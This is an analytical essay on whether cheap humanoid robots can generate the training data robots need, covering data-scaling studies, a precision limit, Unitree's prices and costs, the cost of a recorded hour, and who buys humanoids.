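An extra thousand hours of data improved G1-OP nine times as much at the beginning as at the end. The gain per thousand hours fell at every step, and even at the last rate, getting from 44.1 to 90 percent would take another 68,000 hours. But the gains per doubling of the data, the natural unit for a power law, show no sign of running out. Each doubling added 2.8 points in the first interval, 2.3 in the second and 6.5 in the third.

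Each success rate is based on 1,000 attempts, which gives a margin of error of about three points either way and makes the change over the middle interval uncertain. All four versions also started from the same pretrained parts, one trained on 39,000 hours of video and another on 32,000 hours of robot movements, so the 300-hour model had benefited from far more than 300 hours of data. The researchers trained each version for one pass through its data or until their computing budget ran out, so some of the gain may come from longer training rather than more data.

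The results still allow a rough check on Yao Maoqing's estimate that reaching a 70 to 80 percent success rate on common tasks would take 100 million hours of data. Increasing the data a hundredfold, from 300 hours to 30,000, raised G1-OP's success rate by 27 percentage points. If another hundredfold increase did the same, three million hours would bring it to 71 percent. This extrapolates far beyond the amounts tested, and the common tasks Yao had in mind may be harder than these short ones. But it suggests that 100 million is too high, perhaps by a factor of thirty.

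Success also depended on how much training data there was for each skill. Wiping and sweeping are similar movements, but the data had 824 hours of wiping and 65 of sweeping, and the largest model succeeded at 77 percent of wiping attempts and 3 percent of sweeping attempts. Across 19 groups of skills, having ten times as many hours of a skill was associated with about seven times the odds of success. With that increase, a skill that works 20 percent of the time would work a little over 60 percent of the time. This is a correlation, and some skills are rare in the data because they are hard to record. Zipping had only 16 hours and never worked in 240 attempts. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some demanding skills improved with more data. Straightening objects failed every time with up to 5,000 hours of training data but succeeded 30 percent of the time with 30,000.

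*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) supports the general trend on other hardware. Success rates on 25 tasks rose steadily as pretraining data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar on three makes of robot.

### Pretraining makes new tasks cheaper

AgiBot's test shows how a model performs on a task it wasn't trained on. A company with a customer would normally collect some recordings of the customer's job, and broad data then has a different benefit.

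The Toyota Research Institute measured the effect of more data on robot performance in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then post-trained them on particular tasks. For comparison, it trained separate policies from scratch for each task, using only that task's recordings. It ran 1,800 attempts on real robots, usually 50 for each policy on each task, and the people judging them didn't know which policy was in control. The tasks included coring an apple, fitting a bicycle's brake disc and setting a breakfast table.

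In simulation, the pretrained models needed less than 30 percent of the task data to match policies trained from scratch. On the real breakfast-table task, a pretrained model with 15 percent of the data beat a policy trained from scratch on all of it, which never finished the task. *Physical AI* reports that pretrained models need three to five times less task data. Their advantage grew when the team tested them in conditions that differed from those in training.

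The team also varied the pretraining data, using a quarter, half, or all of its own tasks, or all of them plus public datasets. When the team used only 15 percent of the recordings for a new task, each increase in pretraining data measurably improved the result. With plenty of recordings for the task, the size of the pretraining set mattered less. Broad data therefore helps a company that keeps taking on new jobs much more than one whose robot does the same job for years.

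Pretraining didn't remove the need for task data. Without post-training, the Toyota models did no better on average than the single-task policies, and they did worse in three of eight real-world comparisons. The Toyota team later found an error in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may have hurt these models' performance.

### The precision limit

More data barely improves performance on some tasks. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks with a simulated robot arm that had to put a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance between peg and hole from 10 millimetres down to 4, trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations, and measured how often each policy got the peg in.

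At a given clearance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with a smaller exponent for tighter fits. Halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations at a clearance of 10 millimetres and 38 times as many at 4 millimetres.

The researchers then worked out how many demonstrations *N* a policy needs to reach a fixed success rate at clearance *P*, and found that their results fit

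$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

where *m*, *n* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. When *P* is far above *c*, the fraction is small and tightening the fit costs little. As *P* approaches *c*, the denominator approaches zero and *N* grows without bound. No number of demonstrations gets the robot to a clearance of *c* or less.

For a success rate of 50 percent, the fitted values are 8.59 for *m*, 7.62 for *n* and 2.35 millimetres for *c*. Taking the logarithm to base 2, which makes this formula agree with the failure-rate results, gives:

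| Clearance | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 |
| 7 mm | 710 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 |
| 3 mm | 1.9 million |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 4 millimetres. Going from 5 to 4 millimetres takes about four times as many demonstrations, and going from 4 to 3 would take about 260 times as many.

The limit *c* depends on the whole system, including the equipment. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, *c* rose from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. A robot without that camera could therefore never learn the 3-millimetre fit, however large the fleet collecting its data.

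Changing the demonstrations also changed the limit. The original ones came from a program that stopped at the hole and realigned the peg twice before pushing, which worked about 98 percent of the time at 5 millimetres. Another program pushed straight in and succeeded only about half the time. Policies trained only on its successful attempts had a limit of 1.27 millimetres. The first program had produced moments that looked nearly identical but called for different movements, so the policy could not predict which movement came next.

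These results come from simulations of three tasks, with one training run for each combination of clearance and data. The exact formula may not hold on real machines, but the general point probably will, because a policy can't correct an error that its sensors don't detect.

### What follows for cheap robots

These tests mostly support the first premise, that a shortage of data holds robots back. For everyday handling tasks, success on real robots was still rising at the largest amounts of data anyone had tried. The premise fails for tight assembly work near the precision limit, where adding a camera or using cleaner demonstrations can help more than any realistic amount of extra recording.

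Variety in the data matters a good deal when a company decides where to put its robots. Ten thousand cheap robots would record 10,000 kitchens if each were in a different home, but only one building if all of them were in the same warehouse. This improves the odds for the hypothetical company that sold its robots, since a higher share of its hours would be informative if every buyer's home is different. But each home would provide few informative hours on any one task. Fifty demonstrations at 99 seconds each, the average length in ABC-130K, take less than an hour and a half. After that, the robot has to do something new or the company needs data from another home.

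Collecting varied data doesn't require a robot, though. Lin and colleagues collected all their demonstrations with handheld grippers, and Xiaomi has collected more than 100,000 hours of data that way. A person can take a gripper to several homes in a day, while a robot sold to a customer stays with that customer.

A company can also use data from robots other than its own. G2-90D supplied less than 2 percent of the recordings, but its success rate more than doubled because the model had learned from other machines. This helps a company launch a cheap new robot with very little data of its own. It also helps competitors that can get the same recordings.

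Most of these studies also stop at the point where a robot would start work, but the flywheel depends on robots continuing to learn after that. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mainly describe training before deployment or extra computation during a task, not how a robot keeps turning its own experience into new skills.

Saving money on the wrong parts can undo the benefit of a large fleet. In AgiBot's tests, G1-OP often dropped large cups while shaking them because its gripper couldn't hold them. G2-90D, which has a wider gripper, did better at shaking and stirring despite having far less data. If a cheap robot has a weak grip or no wrist camera, all the data it records will have the same limitation. Robots can fold towels and tidy shelves despite such faults, but a maker that wants its fleet to learn assembly work probably has to spend more on each robot.

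## Why robots got cheaper, and what that does to the cost of an hour of data

Most makers have been spending less on each robot and charging less for it. At Unitree, the Hangzhou company that shipped the most humanoids in 2025, the average price fell by 72 percent in two years. But a cheaper robot reduces only the robot's share of the cost of an hour of data, and for now wages are usually the larger share.

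### What humanoids sell for

Unitree also makes four-legged robots, or quadrupeds, and had sold them for years before its first humanoid. To list on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2026 it had to publish three years of sales and costs. They appear in its prospectus, 宇树科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), which carries the company's Chinese name. Unitree sold 5 humanoids in 2023 at an average of 593,400 yuan, 412 in 2024 at 260,400 yuan, and 5,215 in 2025 at 166,400 yuan, or about $24,500. (Dollar figures here use the mid-2026 rate of about 6.8 yuan.)

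Part of that fall comes from selling a different robot. The five humanoids of 2023 were early versions of the full-size H1. In May 2024 Unitree launched the smaller and cheaper G1, which soon became its main humanoid. The average price across both models falls as the G1's share of sales grows, even if neither model's price changes. Unitree also lowered its prices in 2025, citing competition.

A price cut on a single model is better evidence. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Unitree lowered the starting price of its small R1 humanoid by about a quarter, from 39,900 yuan to 29,900. But Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* had listed a version called the R1 Air at 29,900 yuan in March, so some of the June cut may be a change in which version counts as the basic one.

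Other Chinese makers' prices have fallen too. A few years ago a humanoid in China typically cost several hundred thousand yuan, and China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) lists several that now start below 100,000 yuan. The best-known American price is 1X's $20,000 for NEO.

| Robot | Yuan | Dollars | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 | 1,500 | launch price |
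| Unitree R1 | 29,900 | 4,400 | starting price |
| Booster K1 | 29,900 | 4,400 | starting price |
| Unitree G1 | 85,000 | 12,500 | starting price |
| Astribot T1 (industrial) | 89,900 | 13,200 | starting price |
| 1X NEO | 136,000 | 20,000 | purchase price |
| Unitree, all humanoids | 166,400 | 24,500 | average paid, 2025 |
| Leju Kuavo | 308,100 | 45,300 | average paid, 2025 |

Starting prices understate what customers pay for robots. Unitree's customers paid nearly twice the G1's starting price on average in 2025, because some bought a full-size model and others presumably bought a better-equipped G1. The average price is a better basis for budgeting a fleet that has to pick things up.

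### Where the money goes

Much of a humanoid's cost is in its joints. Each joint is an actuator, which combines a motor, a reducer, a position sensor and a circuit board that controls the current. The reducer is a set of gears that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid has at least twenty of these joints, not counting the fingers, so saving 100 yuan per joint saves at least 2,000 yuan per robot.

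Unitree breaks its costs down by kind of purchase and doesn't give figures for the joints, hands or battery. The humanoids it sold in 2025 cost the company an average of 61,300 yuan each. The table gives a rough breakdown of that cost, using the proportions for the whole company, including quadrupeds.

| Part of the cost | Share | Yuan per average humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical parts (machined, cast and plastic pieces) | 41% | 25,400 |
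| Electronic components (chips, circuit boards) | 18% | 11,200 |
| Electrical parts (batteries, wiring, lights) | 18% | 11,100 |
| Other materials | 4% | 2,300 |
| Factory labour | 8% | 5,000 |
| Factory overheads | 10% | 6,300 |

The true share of materials in a humanoid is somewhat higher, since Unitree reports that humanoids use proportionally more of them. The battery must cost less than 11,100 yuan, because that row includes other items. The cost of the joints is spread over several rows. Unitree buys machined pieces and chips but builds its own motors, reducers and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

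According to China Daily, Unitree develops and makes more than 90 percent of its core components in-house. If a supplier charges 100 yuan for a part that costs it 75, a robot maker that builds the part itself can save up to 25 yuan, minus what it spends on design and running the line. The maker can also design its parts to fit together. Unitree puts a joint's motor, reducer, driver and cooling in one housing, and the outer shell of its robots also serves as the skeleton.

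Unitree's quadrupeds also helped lower the cost of its humanoids, which share some of their parts. The company had sold thousands of quadrupeds before it sold a humanoid, and it gives this as a reason its humanoids have been so profitable. A startup that makes only humanoids has to pay to learn how to manufacture them while it builds its first few hundred.

Guo Tao, a researcher at the Internet Economy Institute consultancy, told China Daily that companies are spreading research spending and the cost of production lines over more robots. Spreading the cost of production lines can't save Unitree much, because its machinery cost about 13 million yuan, less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue. Research spending isn't included in the 61,300 yuan, because accountants record it separately. Labour and overheads, however, fell from 27 percent of production costs in 2024 to 18 percent in 2025. Unitree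 credits faster, more standardised work and the growing share of humanoids.

Other savings come from outside the company and are also available to its rivals. Guo estimates that robot makers can buy more than half of a humanoid's core components from electric-car suppliers. Shuanglin, which makes motors that slide car seats, now uses the same thread- and gear-cutting skills to make roller screws for humanoids. Parts are also becoming standard. Tan Peng of Zhuoyu Technology, a supplier of motors and joints, told Yicai Global that customers used to want custom parts, revise them every three to six months and then order enough for a few dozen robots. In 2026 a first order could be enough for 1,000.

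These savings make it easier for new companies to enter, which pushes prices down further. Unitree warns investors that a price war could also start with its customers, because demand for rented robots may weaken and that would in turn affect the robot makers.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the observation that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law gives the cost of the *n*th unit as

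$$c(n) = c_1\, n^{-b}$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit and *b* determines how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so the saving per doubling, called the learning rate, is $1 - 2^{-b}$. This is the same kind of curve as Generalist's law for prediction error, with robots built in place of hours recorded.

Unitree had sold 5 humanoids by the end of 2023 and 5,632 by the end of 2025, which is about ten doublings. Over the same period the average price fell by 72 percent, or 12 percent per doubling. That would be a respectable learning rate if cost had fallen as fast as price. Wright's law is about cost, and the prospectus makes it possible to separate the two.

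| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Average production cost (yuan) | Gross profit per robot (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 520,200 | 87.7% |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 | 180,400 | 69.3% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 105,100 | 63.2% |

From 2023 to 2025, Unitree's production cost per robot fell by only 16 percent, which is less than 2 percent per doubling. About 97 percent of the drop in price came from a reduction in Unitree's gross profit, which is what remains of the price after production costs.

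The first year is a poor starting point, though. Humanoids were scarce in 2023, five robots are too few to generalize from, and Unitree says that year's figures aren't comparable with later ones. From 2024 to 2025 the cost fell by 23 percent over 3.8 doublings, or 7 percent per doubling. That drop accounted for a fifth of the fall in price. Even the drop in cost reflects a change of product as well as learning, since a G1 is cheaper to make than an H1 from the start.

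Quadrupeds are a better test because Unitree had long been making them in quantity. They cost an average of 21,500 yuan each to make in 2023, 15,600 in 2024 and 13,100 in 2025. Unitree sold 2,403 of them in 2022, according to Gasgoo. Counting from that year, cumulative sales rose from about 5,500 at the end of 2023 to 35,700 at the end of 2025, and the average cost fell by 17 percent with each doubling. Including any earlier sales would make that rate a little higher. The mix of models also changed, towards a cheap consumer robot in 2024 and towards bigger industrial ones afterwards.

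The quadrupeds are also why counting only humanoids exaggerates how much experience Unitree gained. A quadruped has twelve leg joints, so by the end of 2025 Unitree had sold more than 400,000 joints in quadrupeds and perhaps 130,000 in humanoids. While the total number of humanoids sold doubled ten times, the total number of joints sold doubled only about three times, if we crudely treat all joints alike.

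Suppose Unitree's total reaches 50,000 humanoids. If manufacturing cost falls 7 percent each time the total doubles, the average robot would cost about 49,000 yuan to make; at 17 percent, it would cost about 34,000. Either saving is small next to the 105,100 yuan of gross profit on the average robot in 2025, so competition can lower prices further than learning can, at least for a while. A smaller, simpler design can lower them further still, as the R1 did.

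EngineAI's estimate of 100,000 yuan or less for a humanoid is harder to reconcile with these figures. Its chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, says a comparable robot cost more than a million yuan three years earlier, excluding cheap toys, as reported in TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). But Unitree was making the H1 for 73,200 yuan at that time, if its accounts are a fair guide. Either Unitree was far ahead of everyone else, or some of the real cost of those first robots was in its research budget, and both are plausible.

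### Is a low price a payment for data?

A company that sold robots mainly to get data would probably have thin or negative margins at first, as in Hagiu and Wright's model, and would spend heavily on collecting and using the recordings. Unitree did not fit this description in 2025. It kept 63 percent of the price of each humanoid after production costs and spent 8.5 percent of its revenue on research and development, compared with an average of about 25 percent at four competitors.

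Unitree also told investors that it had collected real-world data only on a fairly small scale and run only a few factory trials, because neither the technical route nor the demand was clear. An investor who vetted the company early on called its financial model conservative, in an interview for 张 (2026), *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*. Gasgoo links Unitree's acrobatic performances to data and feedback from robots in use, but in the prospectus Unitree credits its motion control to its own production lines and to reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. It attributes the 2025 price cut to competition and a wish to strengthen its market position.

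In a weaker version of the motive, a company gives up some profit now for a stronger position later. At its 2024 margin, Unitree would have charged about 199,000 yuan for its average humanoid in 2025, 33,000 more than it did. Over 5,215 robots, the difference comes to 172 million yuan. This is a generous estimate of what Unitree gave up, since the G1 has a lower margin than the H1 anyway and higher prices would have reduced sales. Total gross profit on humanoids still rose from 74 million yuan to 548 million, so a company with no interest in data would have made the same choice.

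If Unitree is subsidising any robot, it is probably the R1. To earn the 2025 margin at its new starting price, the R1 would have to cost only about 10,000 yuan to make, and Unitree hasn't published its cost. The company as a whole was still making money in 2026. It forecast an adjusted profit of 236 to 283 million yuan for the first half of the year, according to 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. That is 22 to 25 percent of forecast revenue, down from 35 percent in 2025.

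Cheap robots may pay for data without recording any of it. Unitree first sold many of them at a profit, which made investors willing to fund its data collection. Of the 4.20 billion yuan it originally set out to raise, it earmarked 2.02 billion for robot models. This plan includes a large real-world dataset, a cheaper teleoperation system and automatic labelling, which together are meant to form what Unitree calls a data flywheel.

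Several other makers do lose money, but their losses don't look like data subsidies either. The table uses 2025 figures from the competitor comparison in Unitree's prospectus. Dobot mainly makes robot arms, and Deep Robotics makes quadrupeds.

| Company | Gross margin | R&D as share of revenue | Adjusted net profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 60.4% | 8.5% | 34.8% |
| Deep Robotics | 52.8% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
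| Dobot | 46.5% | 23.2% | −25.0% |
| Leju | 40.8% | 25.2% | −30.1% |
| UBTech | 37.7% | 25.4% | −35.7% |

All five companies sold their products for well over what they cost to make. UBTech lost money because it spent 66 percent of its revenue on research, marketing and administration. Its robots are also expensive. Humanoids brought in 41 percent of its 2 billion yuan in revenue, and it sold 1,079 full-size ones, which suggests a price of around 760,000 yuan each, more than four times Unitree's average.

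Unsold stock can push robot prices below cost even if nobody wants data. The headline of *人形机器人价格大降价* (倪, 2026) describes clearance sales at 50,000 yuan a cartload for humanoids that had cost almost a million yuan a year earlier.

1X is more likely to be paying for data. When a customer asks for more remote help than NEO's monthly fee covers, 1X pays for the extra help and gets more demonstrations. 1X is private and doesn't publish its accounts, so it isn't publicly known how often this happens.

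### The cost of a recorded hour

Whatever the reason for a low price, a company that buys or builds robots to record data benefits from it. The cost of one usable hour of data is

$$C = \frac{P}{Y H} + m + \frac{w}{k\,u}$$

*P* is the price of the robot, *Y* the years it lasts, *H* the usable hours it records in a year, and *m* its upkeep per hour. The operator earns *w* an hour and runs *k* robots. *u* is the share of the operator's paid time that produces usable recordings. The rest is spent on putting objects back in place, failed attempts, breaks and faults.

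The table compares a $100,000 robot with a $16,000 one, which is a little more than the G1's starting price in China. For illustration, it assumes that each robot lasts three years and records 2,000 usable hours a year, and that an operator earns $25 an hour and gets usable data half of the time. Those 2,000 hours therefore take 4,000 hours of paid work a year, or roughly two shifts a day. The table leaves out upkeep.

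| Robots per operator | Cost per hour, $100,000 robot | Cost per hour, $16,000 robot | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $66.67 | $52.67 | 21% |
| 10 | $21.67 | $7.67 | 65% |
| 100 | $17.17 | $3.17 | 82% |

When each robot has its own operator, cutting the robot's price by 84 percent lowers the cost of an hour of data by only a fifth, because $50 of that cost is the operator's pay. Cutting the price further, to the R1's roughly $4,400, would save less than another 4 percent. For a company that records data by teleoperation, robots are already so cheap that further price cuts would barely lower the cost of data.

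The percentage saved is larger when the robot works fewer hours. If it records 1,000 usable hours a year, as it might on a single shift, its price adds twice as much to the cost of each hour, and the same price cut saves 34 percent. Upkeep reduces the saving. If it costs $3 an hour for both robots, the saving is 20 percent with one robot per operator and 57 percent with ten.

Other changes can save more than a cheaper robot. Cutting a robot's price from $100,000 to $16,000 saves $14 per hour of data. Raising the usable share of the operator's time from 50 to 75 percent saves nearly $17, so the cheaper teleoperation system in Unitree's plans is at least as interesting as its cheaper robots. Hiring operators at $10 an hour saves $30 per hour of data.

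With $10 million, a company can buy 100 robots at $100,000 each or 625 at $16,000 each. Running 100 robots on this schedule costs $10 million a year in pay, and running 625 costs $62.5 million. If the company has only $10 million a year for pay, 525 of the 625 robots will stand idle.

A well-funded company could afford these costs. Extrapolating from AgiBot's tests gave an estimate of about three million hours of data for a 71 percent success rate on short tasks. Those hours would cost $158 million with the cheap robots, at $52.67 an hour, and $200 million with the expensive ones. Yao Maoqing's 100 million hours would cost $5.3 billion even with the cheap robots.

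### Cheap hardware after autonomy

In the table, the largest savings from a lower price come where one person looks after many robots, which requires a policy that works most of the time. If one operator runs ten robots, each can need help at most 10 percent of the time, and only if no two need it at once, which in practice they will. If each robot independently needs help 5 percent of the time, two or more will need it at the same moment about 9 percent of the time, and some will have to wait.

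A working policy also changes who pays for the data. Suppose the robot does a job that would otherwise cost an employer $25 an hour, but works at half a person's speed, so that each hour of human work takes two robot-hours. With ten robots per operator, those two hours cost $43.33 using the $100,000 robot and $15.33 using the $16,000 one. Only the cheaper robot costs less than the worker, and it leaves nearly $10 to cover upkeep and profit. The employer then pays for the work, and the data is a by-product, provided that the robot's owner may record it.

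This supports the third premise of the flywheel argument, that price keeps the number of working robots down, but only for robots that can nearly do the job. For those robots, each price cut makes more jobs worth giving to a robot. A lower price on less capable robots mostly attracts buyers who want them for other reasons, such as research and performances. Cheap hardware therefore helps a company least when it most needs data to reach autonomy.

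An expensive robot can still narrow the gap by running at night, if it doesn't need a full-time operator. If both robots record 6,000 hours a year for three years, the $100,000 machine costs $5.56 an hour and the $16,000 machine $0.89, so the gap shrinks from $14 an hour to less than $5. This works only if robots wear out with age. If they wear out with use, running them at night as well wears them out three times as fast, and the gap stays at $14.

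### What a cheap robot gives up

Hands are the easiest part of a robot to leave out. Unitree sells dexterous hands, which have separate fingers, as components, so a robot at its starting price needn't include them. A walking robot without working fingers can still dance or carry a camera around a factory, but it can't collect data on folding a towel. For a company collecting data on handling objects, the price *P* has to include a pair of hands with a firmer grip than AgiBot's G1-OP had.

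Leaving out touch sensors is another saving that affects every recording. A robot without them records what a grasp looked like but not how hard the fingers pressed. Motor current gives a rough idea of the force in a joint, especially when the gear ratio is low, but friction in the gears hides light contact.

Cheaper gears make a robot less precise. A good harmonic reducer, which uses a thin flexible gear with almost no play, positions a joint to within about 15 arcseconds, an error of 0.04 millimetres at the end of a 60-centimetre arm. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, are tougher and cheaper, but an inexpensive one ordinarily has ten arcminutes of play. That much play in a single joint lets the end of the same arm move by 1.7 millimetres, and an arm has several joints. Cameras can correct some of this error, but a robot with these gears starts close to the precision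 limit of a few millimetres that Xu and colleagues found in simulation.

Unitree designs its own planetary reducers to survive impacts, which suits legs that keep hitting the ground. It reports that its fall protection cuts the force of an impact by 30 to 50 percent and failures of joints and electronics by at least 30 percent. So a cheap robot can be sturdy in the ways its maker designed for, but working long shifts places different demands on it. Unitree acknowledges that long, intensive use on one task requires particular attention to battery life, cooling and weight, and that it has limited resources to develop robots for specific jobs.

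Poor durability can cancel the whole saving. At 2,000 hours a year, a $16,000 robot that wears out in under six months costs more per hour than a $100,000 robot that lasts three years. Breakdowns add costs even before the robot wears out, because the operator is still paid while somebody fixes it. If faults reduce the usable share of the operator's time from 50 to 39 percent, the $14 saving is gone, even if the repairs are free.

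Unitree's accounts give one clue to how often its robots fail. At the end of 2025 it had set aside 22 million yuan for warranty repairs, about 1.3 percent of the year's revenue and the same proportion as in the previous two years. On a $16,000 robot that is about $200, or 3 cents an hour over 6,000 hours. But Unitree bases the estimate on past claims, and Gasgoo reports that the main buyers of humanoids are universities and research institutes, which seldom need to run a robot two shifts a day. Robots that collect data for that long may need more repairs.

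## Who buys the cheap robots, and whether their data returns to the maker

A laboratory that buys a humanoid may run it for only a few hours a week, which produces little data, and the laboratory has no obligation to send the maker any of it. Most humanoids sold so far have gone to laboratories, stages, reception desks and data-collection centres, so the size of a maker's fleet is a poor guide to how much data it can train its models on.

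### Who the buyers are

In the first nine months of 2025, research and education brought in 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue, commercial uses such as demonstrations and displays 17.4 percent, and industry 9 percent. Deepak Jayaraj, an executive at the agricultural robotics company Four Growers, took these figures from Unitree's answers to the stock exchange. Hernández Dalas (2026) reposted his article as *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*.

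Little of the 9 percent of humanoid revenue classed as industrial comes from factory work. Live in the Future quotes a passage from the prospectus that puts company receptions and guided tours at roughly 50 to 70 percent of the industrial revenue. That leaves about 2.7 to 4.5 percent of humanoid revenue for manufacturing and inspection. If the same shares held for all of 2025, and these robots sold at the average price, between 140 and 235 of Unitree's 5,215 humanoids went to manufacturing and inspection.

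Newer figures cover the whole industry and count robots instead of revenue. Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's breakdown of the roughly 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. The last column is inferred from the type of work.

| Use | Share | Robots | What a robot there mostly records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 | balance, choreography |
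| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 | demonstrations, experiments |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 | speech, faces, short walks |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 | a few handling tasks, many times over |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 | boxes and parcels |
| Everything else, including homes | 2.7% | 600 | varied |

If all 22,000 of these robots worked 2,000 hours a year, they would log 44 million hours. Only about 7.8 million of those hours would be in factories and warehouses. Neither figure accounts for how much of the data the makers get back.

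Many of the orders come from state-owned companies and government-backed projects. Morgan Stanley told Fortune (2026) that many Chinese orders in 2025, which totalled more than 2 billion yuan, came from state-owned enterprises, for power plants, data centres and entertainment. Reuters reported in The Standard (2026) that most current demand came from universities and government-backed projects. UBTech has enough such customers that it estimates bad debts separately for governments and state-owned companies in its accounts. AgiBot began preparing to list in Hong Kong in July 2026, and its prospectus should show who its customers are.

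Unitree wants to make 75,000 humanoids a year within about five years, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* (2026). Laboratories and stage shows probably can't use that many, so the company would need other kinds of buyers, who are still rare.

### What the robots do all day

At the 2026 Spring Festival gala on Chinese television, 24 of Unitree's G1 robots performed martial arts and vaulted over tables. Repeating such a show teaches a robot little about handling objects. According to Understanding AI, nearly every humanoid company teaches its robots to walk by trial and error in simulation. The same method works for dancing. Performances can still help engineers find out which joints break in hard landings.

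A reception robot walks a short route, talks to visitors and waves. Its recordings are full of faces and voices, which are the least useful data for training a robot to fold towels, and privacy law protects them most strictly.

Research robots do more varied work, including some with their hands. But a laboratory usually buys a G1 to test its own ideas. It writes its own policies, records data in whatever format suits it, and has a reason to keep that data private until it publishes.

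Factory work would provide the most useful data, but there is little of it. Unitree began working with car factories in 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, says the robots there do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task, so Unitree hasn't expanded the programme. Japan Airlines is testing humanoids developed with Unitree for baggage and cargo handling at Tokyo's Haneda Airport until 2028, according to China Daily. This trial is closer to the work that models must learn than stage performances are.

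State Grid, PetroChina and other large companies already regularly use Unitree's four-legged robots to inspect substations, chemical parks and coal mines, Gasgoo reports. Unitree sold more than 33,000 quadrupeds in three years, six times as many as humanoids. But the quadrupeds normally have no arms, so their patrols produce data about terrain and equipment and almost none about picking things up.

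### Robots bought to make data

Some customers want a robot only for the data it records. *Domestic reboot* (Hou, 2026) describes a data-training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district as a school, where nearly 200 human teachers work with 100 humanoids. The teachers wear headsets and hold control levers, and the robots copy them as they take a medicine bottle from a cabinet, sort parcels on a belt or leaf through office files. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports that each robot has its own trainer and that the system records how far each joint turns. The centre covers 10,000 square metres and has full-size copies of 16 settings, including factories, homes and care for the elderly, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Its robots are Kuavos, made by Leju, which lists data collection among the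 main uses of its products.

China has set up more than 40 state-backed centres for training humanoid robots, and Humanoid Guide's *China Expands Humanoid Robot Training Centres* counted 24 in operation. The centres record joint movement, video, touch, pressure and force. The one in Zigong, Sichuan, uses UBTech's Walker S2 robots, which have pressure sensors in their fingertips and torque sensors in their joints, according to All About Industries. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) summarises a Rest of World report on a Shanghai startup where hundreds of young workers spend their days doing tedious work in headsets and exoskeletons.

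If each of the Beijing centre's 200 teachers works 2,000 hours a year and half of that time yields usable recordings, as in the earlier cost example, the centre would produce roughly 200,000 hours of recordings a year. It is supposed to be the country's largest, so 24 centres would produce at most 4.8 million hours a year. At that maximum rate, they would produce the three million hours extrapolated from AgiBot's tests in about eight months.

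Two problems make the real value much lower. Many early centres had no common standard, and much of their data doesn't work on other platforms, according to Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development*. China's industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies began a joint campaign in 2026 to fix this. The settings may also limit what a policy learns. Lin and colleagues' bottle policy stopped improving when all the extra demonstrations came from the same 16 places. A centre with 16 settings can swap objects and tasks, so its policies won't stall that badly, but each mock kitchen still gives them only one kitchen to learn from.

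The centres also complicate the evidence for the flywheel. They buy robots because data is scarce, so their orders don't show that customers want robots for work. A centre can use a robot that can't do any job unaided, as long as a person can control it. Selling to centres therefore gets the maker around Pathak's chicken-and-egg problem, at least in its sales figures, because the robots bring in money before they can do useful work unaided.

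The demand is limited, though. Forty centres with 100 robots each would need 4,000 robots, fewer than the industry shipped for data production and research in the first half of 2026. If the robots last three years, replacing them would take about 1,300 a year. Orders would fall sooner if handheld grippers or human video turned out to be good enough. Lower robot prices wouldn't raise orders much, since wages are a centre's main cost.

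Selling robots to a centre also doesn't guarantee the maker any data. Whoever runs the centre has the recordings, so a maker that only supplied the hardware needs an agreement to get them. Makers that run their own centres don't need an agreement, but they have to pay the operators.

### From the robot to the maker's servers

For a sold robot's data to reach its maker, the robot has to record its work in enough detail, store the recording, and upload it over the customer's network with permission. Joint data is easy to record, since thirty joints, each reporting position, speed and torque 50 times a second in four-byte numbers, produce about 65 megabytes an hour. Video is much larger. At a typical compressed rate of four megabits a second, one high-definition camera produces 1.8 gigabytes an hour, so a robot with one camera on its head and one on each wrist produces 43 gigabytes in an eight-hour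 shift.

A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second could send that much data overnight, in just under five hours. A factory with 100 robots would need more than a gigabit a second to send everything live. If the robots can recognise the interesting parts, such as the minute before a failure, they could upload only those.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a Unitree G1, a cheap humanoid, connected to servers in China within seconds of starting. Every 300 seconds it sent a report on its physical state and operating status, without notifying its owner or requesting consent. A separate program handled software updates and received commands.

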